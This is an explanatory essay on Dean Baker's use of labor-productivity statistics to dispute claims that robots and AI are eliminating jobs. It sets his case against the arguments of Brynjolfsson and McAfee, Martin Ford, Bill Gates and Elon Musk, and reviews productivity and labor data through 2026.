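# Dean Baker's disagreements with techno-optimist and job-loss writers on automation

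## Dean Baker's argument and the statistic it rests on

Dean Baker is an American macroeconomist who has argued since the early 2010s that robots, software and artificial intelligence are destroying far less work than many technologists, authors and journalists describe. In 1999 he and Mark Weisbrot founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a progressive think tank in Washington. He has also spent much of his career criticizing economic journalism, first in a weekly commentary, the Economic Reporting Review, then on his blog, Beat the Press, and now also in a Substack newsletter. Baker was among the first economists to identify the US housing bubble. His CEPR profile, *Dean Baker*, lists a paper from 2002, about five years before the crash, that asked whether the run-up in home prices was real or another bubble.

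For both house prices and automation, Baker took a story that many well-informed people believed and compared it with published government statistics. For automation, the statistic is labor productivity.

### What the statistic measures

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it every quarter, and its handbook chapter *Productivity Measures* defines it as an index of real (inflation-adjusted) output divided by an index of hours worked. The series for nonfarm business leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions, household employees and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. It includes the hours of the self-employed and unpaid family workers. BLS counts hours at work but not paid time off, so additional paid vacation does not raise measured hours.

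Baker treats growth in this ratio as a measure of how fast machines are replacing people. When a machine takes over a task, a firm can make the same output with fewer hours of work, so its output per hour rises. If machines were taking over tasks across the whole economy, the national figure would rise fast. In *Morning Edition Tells Us That Most Workers Think Like Most Economists*, a post about a radio segment, Baker (2018) described productivity growth as "the rate at which technology is displacing workers."

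Baker does not treat robots as a separate category. In *Lack of Demand Is the Economy's Problem, Not Automation*, Baker (2016) pointed out that a car worker is in the same position whether a robot does the job better or a new assembly line needs half as many people. His favorite precedent is farming. Agriculture employed more than half of American workers in the 19th century and employs around 1 percent now, as he noted in a June post for CEPR (2023), and the country still exports food.

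Equating productivity growth with displacement is a little imprecise. BLS's *Technical Note* warns that productivity reflects many influences, including capital investment and how fully firms use their capacity. According to BLS's *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, private nonfarm productivity rose 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2018. More capital per hour accounts for 0.7 points of that, a more educated and experienced workforce for 0.3, and multifactor productivity, the growth that measured inputs do not explain, for the remaining 0.4. The education part is hardly a case of machines taking jobs, and Baker's own 2023 post lists better-educated workers among the reasons productivity rises. Other influences can lower productivity growth and so hide some displacement, which affects how far the test can be relied on.

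Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or hours because a technology now does the work, whether or not the worker finds another job. Technological unemployment, by contrast, is lasting joblessness across the whole economy from the same cause. Baker accepts that displacement happens all the time. In one Beat the Press entry, he grants that new technology may put specific jobs at risk but insists that workers as a group have no reason to fear it.

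### From productivity to jobs

A piece of accounting connects the statistic to employment. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank where Baker used to work, sets it out in EPI's *Don't Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s*. Output equals output per hour times the number of hours. In annual growth rates the multiplication becomes, very nearly, an addition, and rearranging it gives:

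growth in hours worked = growth in output − growth in productivity

According to BLS's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*, output grew 2.7 percent that year, productivity grew 1.9 percent, and hours worked grew by the difference, 0.8 percent.

The identity holds whatever the causes, so it cannot rule out technology as a cause of job loss. But anyone explaining a loss of work must say which term changed, because hours can stagnate when productivity grows faster or when output grows more slowly. *Before blaming the robots* (2014) applies the identity to two decades. In the 1990s, job growth of 1.5 percent a year equaled output growth of 3.3 percent minus productivity growth of 1.8 percent. In the 2000s, job growth fell to 0.3 percent, with output growing 2.4 percent and productivity 2.1 percent. Productivity growth had risen by 0.3 percentage points, while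 output growth had fallen by 0.9. In 2016, when employment among people aged 25 to 54 was still well below its pre-recession level, Baker likewise argued that the economy was short of demand and that larger government deficits or smaller trade deficits would have created jobs.

Suppose an economy has 160 million jobs, and hours per worker and total output stay the same. If productivity rises 1.3 percent in a year, about 157.9 million workers can produce what 160 million did before, so the economy needs about 2.1 million fewer workers. If productivity rises 3 percent, it needs about 4.7 million fewer. To halve the labor needed within ten years, output per hour would have to double, which takes productivity growth of about 7.2 percent a year. In reality output does grow, and that growth has to make up for the lost jobs before employment can rise.

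Baker made a similar calculation in the June 2023 post. Researchers at Oxford had estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two." Baker supposed that AI did eliminate 47 percent of jobs over two decades while GDP stayed constant, and found that the implied productivity growth roughly matched the 3 percent a year of the postwar boom. (It comes to 3.2 percent.) Few people remember the 1950s and 1960s as a jobs catastrophe. But Baker used the longer of the two timetables. Losing the same share of jobs in one decade would require productivity growth of about 6.6 percent a year, more than double the postwar rate.

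In CEPR's *Cheap Thoughts on Productivity Growth* (2016), Baker described his other thought experiment, which doesn't involve robots. He imagined cutting employment in restaurants and retail by half. The two sectors then had just over 27 million workers, about 22 percent of private employment. He estimated that the cut would raise measured productivity by 11 percent, or a little over one percentage point a year if it took a decade. Losing more than 13 million jobs over ten years would therefore raise growth from 1.3 percent only part of the way back to the postwar rate.

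### Why assisting counts as displacing

Baker mostly rejects the distinction, common in writing about AI, between tools that help workers and tools that replace them. CEPR's *When AI Assists Workers, It Is Displacing Them* (2023) uses lawyers as an example. An AI program drafts a brief and cites the relevant cases, and a lawyer checks the citations and reasoning before filing it. If the program lets a typical lawyer do twice as much work in an hour, half as many lawyers can do the existing volume of legal work.

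Baker acknowledges that cheaper legal work may lead people to sue when they otherwise would not have, and that the people they sue then need lawyers too. By the identity, doubling productivity halves hours only if output stays the same. If demand for legal work also doubled, hours would not fall. Baker expects demand to rise by less than that "as a general rule," but he gives no evidence for this in the post, and how much demand rises surely varies by trade.

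Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) summarizes a paper whose authors believe that some AI tools make expertise more valuable by extending it to places it could not otherwise reach. Their examples include teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners. Such tools raise total output as well as output per hour, so hours need not fall. Baker's accounting allows for this. The disagreement is over how much new work the tools create, and for whom.

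In a June 2023 post, Baker describes a medical technician who feeds test results into an AI system and gets back a diagnosis, while earning less than a third of a doctor's pay. The tool extends the technician's expertise but displaces the doctor, and Baker welcomes that displacement.

### The record to 2019

Baker has often described the history of American productivity, usually by comparing the slow growth since about 2005 with the faster growth of 1947 to 1973. He divided the record into four periods in CEPR's *If the Machines Are Taking our Jobs, They Are Hiding It* (2015). The table uses those periods, extends the last one to 2019, and compares his figures with official ones for nonfarm business, most of them from BLS's *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The last column repeats the calculation for 160 million jobs and fixed output, using Baker's rates.

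| Period | Baker's figure (percent a year) | BLS figure (percent a year) | Jobs no longer needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | about 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 million |
| 1973–95 | about 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.5, by sub-period | 2.4 million |
| 1995–2005 | about 3.0 | 2.5, then 3.0 after 2000 | 4.7 million |
| 2005–19 | about 1.3 | 1.4 (for 2007–19) | 2.1 million |

Baker slightly rounds up the growth rates for the fast periods, but the pattern is there in the official numbers. He calls the years from 1947 to 1973 the Golden Age because rapid productivity growth came with low unemployment and rising wages. He also thinks the headline rates understate how much better those years were than the 1995–2005 boom. Equipment now wears out or becomes obsolete faster, so more of each year's output goes to replacing it.

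His figure for the slow years after 2005 varies. It was 1.4 percent for the previous decade in his 2015 Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The job-killing-robot myth*, under 1.1 percent in October 2016 and 1.3 percent by 2019. Different start and end dates explain some of this variation, and data revisions probably explain some too. His figure for 1947–73 changes more. In a May 2026 column, *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he gives only 2.4 percent, which suggests a broader measure of the economy than the one he used before. Anyone comparing his columns across years should check that they use the same data series. These differences don't change the finding that growth slowed after 2005, though EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* reports that it has picked up since mid-2022.

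### The three claims of 2019

Baker combined these arguments in a February 2019 essay sarcastically titled *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry*. He wrote that if robots are going to drive the trucks, stock the shelves and run the checkouts, productivity growth must rise massively. He objected that this rise has not been happening, that no one who designs policy expects it, and that it would probably be good for workers if it came.

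The evidence for the first objection is the bottom row of the table and the two years before the essay, when productivity growth averaged less than 1.2 percent despite low unemployment. Baker admits he had hoped that a tight labor market would push firms to economize on labor and so raise productivity growth, but it had not yet done so.

Manufacturing gave Baker a sharper test because robots are concentrated there. In a May 2017 post for CEPR, he discussed press coverage of a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had attributed a substantial share of lost factory jobs to robots. American firms had been adding about 22,000 robots a year, compared with a peak of around 16,000 before the Great Recession. Yet manufacturing productivity had grown less than 0.2 percent annually over the previous four years, whereas rates above 4 percent had once been common. This slow growth is evidence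 against blaming robots for weak job growth in those years. It is weaker evidence against the study itself, because robots could have eliminated jobs in some factories and towns while other factors held down average productivity growth.

Baker turned to official projections for the second objection. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, expected potential productivity to grow 1.8 percent a year over the following decade. The Social Security trustees assumed 1.68 percent for the whole economy, which Baker converted to just under 1.9 percent for nonfarm business. Both rates were higher than the recent rate but far below that of the Golden Age.

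He then conceded that the same forecasters had missed both the upturn that began in 1995 and the slowdown that began in 2006. Baker concluded only that believers in mass job loss should know they are betting against the consensus of the profession. Even that may give the consensus too much weight, because both misses came at turning points and the job-loss writers are predicting another one. A forecast that productivity will continue much as before is little evidence of whether they are right.

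The projections are more useful as a check on consistency. When the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee predicted mass displacement by AI in the *New York Times*, Baker replied that Lee was in effect forecasting a boom in productivity, and with it a huge rise in GDP growth. His post on the radio segment had estimated that productivity growth of 3 percent would allow GDP to grow at close to 4 percent. The 2026 column applies the same point to people who worry about the national debt. Such growth would shrink debt relative to GDP, so nobody can coherently expect both an AI boom and a debt crisis.

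Baker's third and boldest objection does not depend on the other two. He argued that productivity grew at nearly 3 percent in the Golden Age and again from 1995 to 2005, and that both periods had relatively low unemployment and strong wage growth. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for two years out of concern that a tight labor market would push up wages and then prices. Baker argued that faster productivity growth eases that concern, because a firm whose workers produce more per hour can pay them more without raising prices.

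In 2019, hourly compensation rose 3.6 percent and productivity rose 1.9 percent, so labor costs per unit of output rose 1.7 percent. If productivity had grown 3 percent, the same raises would have increased unit labor costs by only about 0.6 percent, and the Fed would have had much less reason to hold back hiring.

This evidence supports only "probably," because two good episodes are a small sample and Baker agrees that nothing guarantees workers a share of the gains. He wrote in 2018 that if the next upturn brings high unemployment and weak wages, deliberate policy will be to blame, a view that rests on his wider account of inequality. The postwar record also covers sustained productivity growth only up to about 3 percent a year. In the 2019 essay, Baker asks why 4 or 5 percent should be any different, when the extra output could go into higher pay or shorter hours. It is a fair question,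 but the US has had no long stretch of growth that fast since 1947, and the 7.2 percent needed to halve the demand for labor in a decade is even further outside the record. Baker did describe one way things could go wrong. In 2016 he called it plausible that the Fed might raise rates to slow job creation while technology was displacing more and more workers, and he said the fault would lie with the Fed.

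## Brynjolfsson and McAfee on accelerating technology, and the replies

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made the best-known case for the view Baker disputes. Both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when they published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011, and they expanded the argument in *The Second Machine Age* in 2014. They predicted that digital technology would soon make the economy grow much faster, while many economists at the time expected a long stagnation. They also argued that many people were already losing work and pay because of the technology.

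### Bounty, spread and the Great Decoupling

Brynjolfsson and McAfee based their prediction of faster growth on repeated doubling. Computing power had doubled every year or two for decades, and each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. According to a review republished as Portside's *"The Second Machine Age" by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee*, they expected sudden results because the early doublings brought advances that people could still imagine, while the later ones brought machines that could drive on a highway, translate between languages and grade essays. Atkinson (2014), in *Choosing a future*, notes that they also cited the digitization of nearly everything and the way innovations combine. A driverless car, for example, combines cheap sensors, digital road maps and location signals from other people's phones.

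Brynjolfsson and McAfee used "bounty" for technology's gains in output, wealth and consumer choice, and "spread" for the widening gaps in wages, income and wealth. According to EPI's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, they wrote that technology was not the only force behind the spread but "one of the main ones."

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main statistical evidence was what they called the Great Decoupling. Productivity and employment rose together for decades after the Second World War, but from the late 1990s productivity kept rising while employment flattened. They also used the term for the lag of typical pay behind productivity. They listed tax changes, globalization, and digital machines that substitute for human labor among the causes.

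The gap opened between 1995 and 2005, when Baker agrees that productivity was growing at close to its Golden Age rate. His point about slow productivity growth applies only to the years after that, so it does not refute this argument.

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines* objects to the chart on different grounds, replacing labor productivity with total factor productivity (also called multifactor productivity). On that measure, jobs and productivity grew together until about 1980, and jobs have grown faster since. This objection is weak if the question is whether machines displace workers, because robots are capital and total factor productivity leaves out the gains from giving each worker more capital. The objection would also count against Baker's own test.

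### Why job growth slowed in the 2000s

Lawrence Mishel, an EPI economist, gave a better reply, and Jared Bernstein, a former chief economist to Vice President Joe Biden, took it up. Mishel had calculated the growth rates given earlier for the 1990s and 2000s. By those figures, job growth fell from 1.5 to 0.3 percent a year, with slower output growth accounting for three-quarters of the fall and faster productivity growth for the rest.

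Bernstein (2014), in *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right*, calculated that jobs would have grown 1.2 percent a year if output had kept growing at its 1990s rate of 3.3 percent a year and productivity had grown at its actual rate. The economy would then have gained seven million more full-time jobs. Bernstein had plotted a version of the decoupling chart himself a few years earlier, and it had surprised him.

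Mishel also pointed out that fast productivity growth had not stopped job growth in the late 1990s, when demand was strong. Productivity grew 2.4 percent a year, faster than between 2000 and 2007, while hours worked grew 1.9 percent a year, the fastest rate of any period he examined.

Technology might itself have weakened demand, since workers replaced by machines have less to spend, which slows the growth of output. Bernstein considered this possibility but found little sign of it in the data. Business investment in equipment and software slowed in the 2000s, when a wave of automation should have sped it up. He acknowledged that computers were getting cheaper, so a given budget bought more of them, but he thought that large trade deficits and the housing bubble better explained the weak demand.

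Bernstein did not claim to have disproved Brynjolfsson and McAfee, and they had already conceded part of his point. EPI quotes their 2011 statement that sluggish demand was "in large part to blame for today's lack of jobs," although they thought deeper trends also contributed. For the 2000s, Mishel and Bernstein have the stronger case. They can explain most of the slowdown without any change in technology, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee offered little direct evidence linking particular technologies to the national total.

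### Baker's explanation of unequal pay

To explain changes in pay, Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on skill-biased technical change, the theory that new technology raises demand for educated workers relative to others, which widens pay gaps. The simple version describes a race between technology and education, in which more schooling brings steadily higher pay. A later version, job polarization, holds that computers eliminate routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale while jobs at the top and bottom grow in number.

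Baker has answered this theory in several essays that do not mention Brynjolfsson and McAfee. One is *Rising Inequality* (Solman and Baker, 2013), a guest essay for PBS with an introduction by the journalist Paul Solman. In it, Baker named the MIT economist David Autor as the leading proponent of polarization. He accepted that polarization explained some of the pattern of the 1990s. But in the 2000s, low-paid occupations gained share while middle-paid and high-paid occupations both lost it. Wage inequality followed much the same course in both decades, so Baker argued that rising demand for high-paid work could hardly be the cause. He added that demand for skilled workers had also grown in the three decades after the Second World War without increasing wage inequality.

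Baker drew on work by Mishel and two colleagues, and Mishel's review of *The Second Machine Age* addresses the education version. The pay advantage of college graduates rose only 5 percentage points after 1995, after rising three times as much in the previous 16 years. Graduates' wages had been flat for a decade. Mishel argued that the two versions cannot both be true, because middle-wage workers gain on low-wage workers in one and lose ground to them in the other. Each might fit a different decade, but neither fits the 2000s, when digital technology should have had its largest effect.

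Neither version explains incomes at the very top. According to Baker, the top 1 percent's share of before-tax income doubled from 10 to 20 percent after the late 1970s. Brynjolfsson and McAfee attributed such gains to "superstar" markets, in which technology lets a single winner serve everyone. Mishel replied that executive pay and the growth of finance account for two-thirds of the increase at the top. He noted that firms had been growing for decades before executive pay rose sharply, so managing larger companies could not fully explain the rise.

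Baker instead blames several policies. Trade agreements put American factory workers in competition with workers in Mexico and China who earn a fraction of their pay, but left doctors, dentists and lawyers protected from similarly low-paid competitors. Deregulation and the promise to rescue banks that are "too big to fail" enriched people in finance. In the Los Angeles Times, he also blamed the Federal Reserve for fighting inflation at the expense of jobs.

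Of the items on the list, Baker has the best evidence for unions. He writes in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker 2026) that about a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6 percent now. He blames laws that made organizing harder, beginning with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Congress passed that act at the start of the Golden Age, so it can explain the later decline only if its effects built up slowly. His comparison with Canada is more persuasive, because Canada has a similar economy and the same technology, but its unions have shrunk much less.

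Baker addresses technology most directly when he writes about patents and copyrights. Baker (2015) argued that technology is knowledge, which nobody owns until a government grants a monopoly on it. Without such monopolies, he argued, robots would build other robots, and a household could buy one for a few dollars. Baker (2016), in *How intellectual property rules help the rich and hurt the poor*, used prescription drugs as a real example. Americans were going to spend over $430 billion on them that year, and he estimated that they would cost 10 to 20 percent as much in a free market. A course of the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi had a list price of $84,000 in the United States, while a high-quality generic version sold for $200 in India.

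On those figures, patents and related protections raised drug spending by roughly $344 to $387 billion, about 2 percent of GDP. That is a large transfer, but the top 1 percent's share of income rose by ten percentage points, and some of the extra drug spending pays for research and ordinary salaries. Baker agrees that research needs funding and would have the government pay for more of it. He makes a good case that policy contributed to the rise in inequality, but he does not estimate how much each of his causes contributed, so his essays do not show how much of the rise technology might explain.

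Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a cause. A software patent makes its owner rich only if the software is useful, so either side could cite the fortune as evidence. Baker argues in CEPR's *Yet Another New York Times Column Gets the Story on Automation* that inequality from technology results from "our policies on technology." His position allows for much of what Brynjolfsson and McAfee called "spread," but treats it as something governments chose.

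### The productivity J-curve

If technology was accelerating, as Brynjolfsson argued, productivity should have been growing quickly, but after 2005 it grew slowly. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought the simplest explanation was that digital inventions were not very important. Prospect reports that he compared average growth of 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 with 1.59 percent from 1972 to 2012. Gordon called driverless cars "so minor compared to the invention of the car itself."

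Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson acknowledged the puzzle, describing transformative technologies that were visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson explains it with the productivity J-curve. A major technology brings benefits only after firms have reorganized their work, retrained people and developed new processes. These investments take many hours of work, but official statistics mostly do not count the results as output.

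Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a week. Their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 900 units. Paid hours have not changed, so measured productivity drops 10 percent, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. Once the redesign is finished, the same 100 workers make 1,150 units. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low point but is only 15 percent above its original level. On a chart, the dip and the steeper rise look like a J. The official figures understate progress in the first phase and overstate it in the second.

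This argument undercuts only part of Baker's check. During the dip the firm still employs all 100 workers, so slow productivity growth remains good evidence that machines are not yet reducing the total need for labor. The J-curve therefore does not support the claim that technology had already caused large hidden job losses. But it makes slow growth today a poor guide to growth in ten years, which weakens any forecast that extends the recent past.

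Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees firms at every stage of the curve, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thinks some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not yet applied it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and made large gains.

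### The pickup of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson announced that the rise in productivity had begun. BLS had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had continued to grow. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Brynjolfsson said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase," but cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm the trend.

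Ma's article cites a forecast of 3.7 percent annualized GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2025. The official estimate a few days later was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article in The Nightly. Output grew 2.2 percent for the year and employment grew 0.1 percent. The gap between these two growth rates has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

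Even so, productivity growth has picked up, and Mishel's arithmetic now gives a different result than it did for the 2000s, when weak output held back job growth. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares recent years with 2013–19. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year to 2.4 percent after 2022. Labor input grew more slowly by about 1.3 points a year, while output growth barely changed. The main change was therefore in productivity, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument requires.

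The identity still does not show the cause, which CSIS thinks was mostly not AI. Firms had kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021, and then let their payrolls shrink relative to output. The industries that had kept the most extra workers later cut back the most on labor, and none of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted those cutbacks. CSIS also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series in which total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard people and equipment are worked, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. The industry comparison is the stronger evidence, but its detailed productivity data end in 2024, before the most capable AI systems arrived.

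Later studies also find a small role for AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effects on national productivity and employment were small so far, apart from some effect on early-career workers and a few occupations. They judged that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predated generative AI, but thought large and lasting gains were likely to come, which is close to Brynjolfsson's view. Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which productivity grew 2.1 percent a year.

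Syverson (2026), who co-wrote work on the productivity puzzle with Brynjolfsson, found that sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2025 also contributed more to the acceleration. He called the results mixed because chance might explain the relationship.

The clearest gains are in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector has grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so AI can explain at most part of the increase. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. Even if its output had not grown, a 13.7 percent gain would have eliminated about 350,000 jobs out of 160 million in the whole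 economy.

Productivity then grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent, BLS reported on November 5, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This was more than expected, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026). In manufacturing the rate was only 0.3 percent. The annualized rate is what a full year at the quarter's pace would produce; productivity rose about 0.9 percent in the quarter itself. Over the full year it rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent annualized. A single strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Productivity had also grown at a 4.9 percent rate in one quarter of 2025, which Fortune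 (2026) linked to scant hiring and spending by wealthier households.

Six days before the release, in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) predicted a "modest upturn" in the quarter to slightly over 2 percent, well below the rates of the 1990s boom and the Golden Age. The quarterly figure was much higher than he predicted, though the figure for the year was about 2 percent.

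Baker does not think AI explains the weak job market either. In *The Trump Economy*, Baker (2026) attributed the slowdown mainly to deportations, which had cut net immigration to nearly zero, and to tariffs. In December he still saw only "limited evidence" of an effect from AI (Baker 2026, *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*). The unemployment rate supports him against the view that technological unemployment has arrived, since it fell to 4.03 percent in November even as payrolls shrank by 6,000 (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*).

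But a shortage of workers explains only why hiring slowed. By itself, it would also have slowed output, but output kept growing, so something must have raised output per hour. The cause may have been the release of surplus workers that CSIS describes, or a scarcity of labor that forced firms to economize, as Baker had hoped would happen before 2019. AI could also have contributed.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity adjustment for AI to its projections for the first time. Baker cites the office as a fellow skeptic because it foresees no massive acceleration. CSIS thinks even this adjustment is premature. It calculates that if the whole labor-driven part of the recent productivity pickup reversed, federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade.

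So far workers have received little of the gain. Their pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Baker's October figures show that total real compensation rose just 0.9 percent over the year. The falling share fits both Brynjolfsson and McAfee's theory, which predicts a decline when machines substitute for labor, and Baker's, which predicts one when workers have little bargaining power. The decline also means that productivity growth of about 2 percent, with unemployment near 4 percent, has not been enough to bring back the broad wage gains of the Golden Age.

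## Martin Ford and the technology executives on the end of work, and Baker's replies

Martin Ford, a software engineer and businessman, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that automation would eventually leave most adults unable to find a job, a worse outcome than slow job growth and unequal pay. Bill Gates and other technology executives have since made similar predictions about AI, and Baker has answered some of these executives by name.

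### Ford's jobless future

Economists often dismiss such predictions as the "Luddite fallacy." They argue that the economy creates other jobs for people whom machines put out of work, as it did for farmhands after agriculture mechanized. Ford doubted that this would continue. Selinger (2015), in *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble*, quotes his reason: "machines themselves are turning into workers." A tractor still needs a driver, but if machines can do whole jobs on their own, including the new jobs that growth creates, displaced workers have no other jobs to move into.

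Ford didn't think educated workers would be safe from automation. Companies record nearly everything they do, and he expected learning algorithms to train on those records until work that had seemed too varied to automate became predictable. Software was already sorting legal documents, writing news stories and grading essays. He thought health workers who deal with patients in person would keep their jobs longer than radiologists. According to Hanson, in *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, Ford thought simple robots specialized for particular jobs would do enough damage without human-level machine intelligence.

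Ford also feared a collapse in consumer demand. Workers are also customers, so if they lose their wages to machines, businesses sell less and need even fewer workers. He therefore wanted higher taxes on the rich to pay for a guaranteed minimum income, which would support spending and make it safer for people to take risks.

Ford's historical evidence is weaker than his argument about the future. He pointed out that a typical production worker earned about 13 percent less in 2013 than in 1973, although productivity had risen 107 percent. That productivity increase averages only about 1.8 percent a year, well below the Golden Age rate. His figures show that pay fell behind productivity, but not that machines were replacing people faster than before. He also cited the lack of net job growth in the 2000s, which Mishel and Bernstein trace mostly to weak output. Ford recognized that his case depends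 on what future machines can do.

Baker does not appear to have answered Ford by name, but he answered Ford's argument in a May 2015 Los Angeles Times essay. In it he quotes a newspaper op-ed about machines "coming for more and more jobs," recalls Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* as an earlier version of the story, and names only one economist, David Autor.

### Gates, Yang and Musk

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a robot tax in February 2017. A worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays tax on that income, he said, so a robot that takes over the work should face a similar tax (Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, reports the interview). He wanted the tax both to slow automation temporarily and to pay for help for people who lost their jobs, according to Powers, in *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?*

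Baker (2017), in *Bill Gates Is Clueless on the Economy*, replied that a robot tax was a tax on productivity growth, which had averaged less than 0.6 percent a year over the previous six years. He added that fears about budget deficits, or about too few workers to support retirees, are really fears that each worker produces too little. Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, asked why Gates had singled out robots and not, say, the kiosks that print boarding passes. On the evidence of 2017, the critics were right, because productivity was growing so slowly that there was little displacement for a tax to slow down.

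The entrepreneur Andrew Yang made mass unemployment from automation the central warning of his 2019 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. Baker used the same arguments against him as in the 2019 essay on robots and called him "wrong about the present and recent past."

Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay with a stronger argument. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he writes that Americans' move from farming to office work took several generations and created jobs that required human cognition. AI can substitute for that cognition, and firms can adopt it quickly. Robots will follow, competing with people for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. People displaced from one industry would then find AI spreading through the others too.

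Coding, the subject Gates considers he knows best, provides some evidence. He said that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026)). Programming is the kind of work that once absorbed the children of displaced factory workers. But even if AI codes better than experts, Gates expects cheaper software to create new demand, so that software engineering loses fewer jobs than other fields.

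Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, makes larger claims. He predicts that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*), and Fortune quotes his estimate that AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve physical work. If firms were using AI to that extent, output per hour would be rising fast, yet it rose only 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income." But when a reporter at the White House in September objected that people might have no job, he cited the historical precedent that Gates rejects. "Jobs have always changed," he answered, recalling the buildings full of clerks who once calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

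Gates still wants a tax, now on robots and AI tokens, the units of text that AI systems process. He argues that employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. (They deduct wages too, so the payroll tax creates much of the bias toward robots.) He concedes that his tax would be inefficient but thinks a richer society could afford the inefficiency to keep people employed (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He would also make some work "Human Reserved," and has suggested childcare and jury service, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

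### Weak demand

Baker responds to the fear that demand will collapse by arguing that governments know how to create it. In 2017 he wanted the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates as productivity rose, and the government to run larger budget deficits and spend the money on childcare, education and infrastructure. In 2016 he had also recommended smaller trade deficits, which would move orders from foreign producers to American ones.

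This is a good answer to half of Ford's argument. Lost wages need not reduce total spending if the government replaces them, as it could through Ford's guaranteed income. Inflation is less of an obstacle to such spending when machines are producing more. Baker made that point about deficits in 2017, and Musk now makes it about the federal checks he proposes, in a post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026).

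But Ford and Gates could reply that more spending creates jobs only if people do the extra work. Gates contrasts AI with the Depression, when unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and fell once demand, investment and growth returned. He expects the effects of AI to outlast any economic cycle. If automated factories filled the new orders, a smaller trade deficit would add few jobs. Spending on care and teaching would add more, at least while people prefer a human carer or teacher. Baker's public spending and Gates's reserved jobs could therefore have much the same effect on childcare.

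### What the Golden Age can show

Baker (2026) names both Gates and Musk in a Labor Day column in *On the Money*, and his main evidence is again the Golden Age. He adds that many European countries had even faster productivity growth in those years and also shared the gains widely. These cases extend the record to faster productivity growth than the United States has ever achieved. But Europe was rebuilding after a war and catching up with methods that American firms already used, and people who left its farms could find work in factories and offices.

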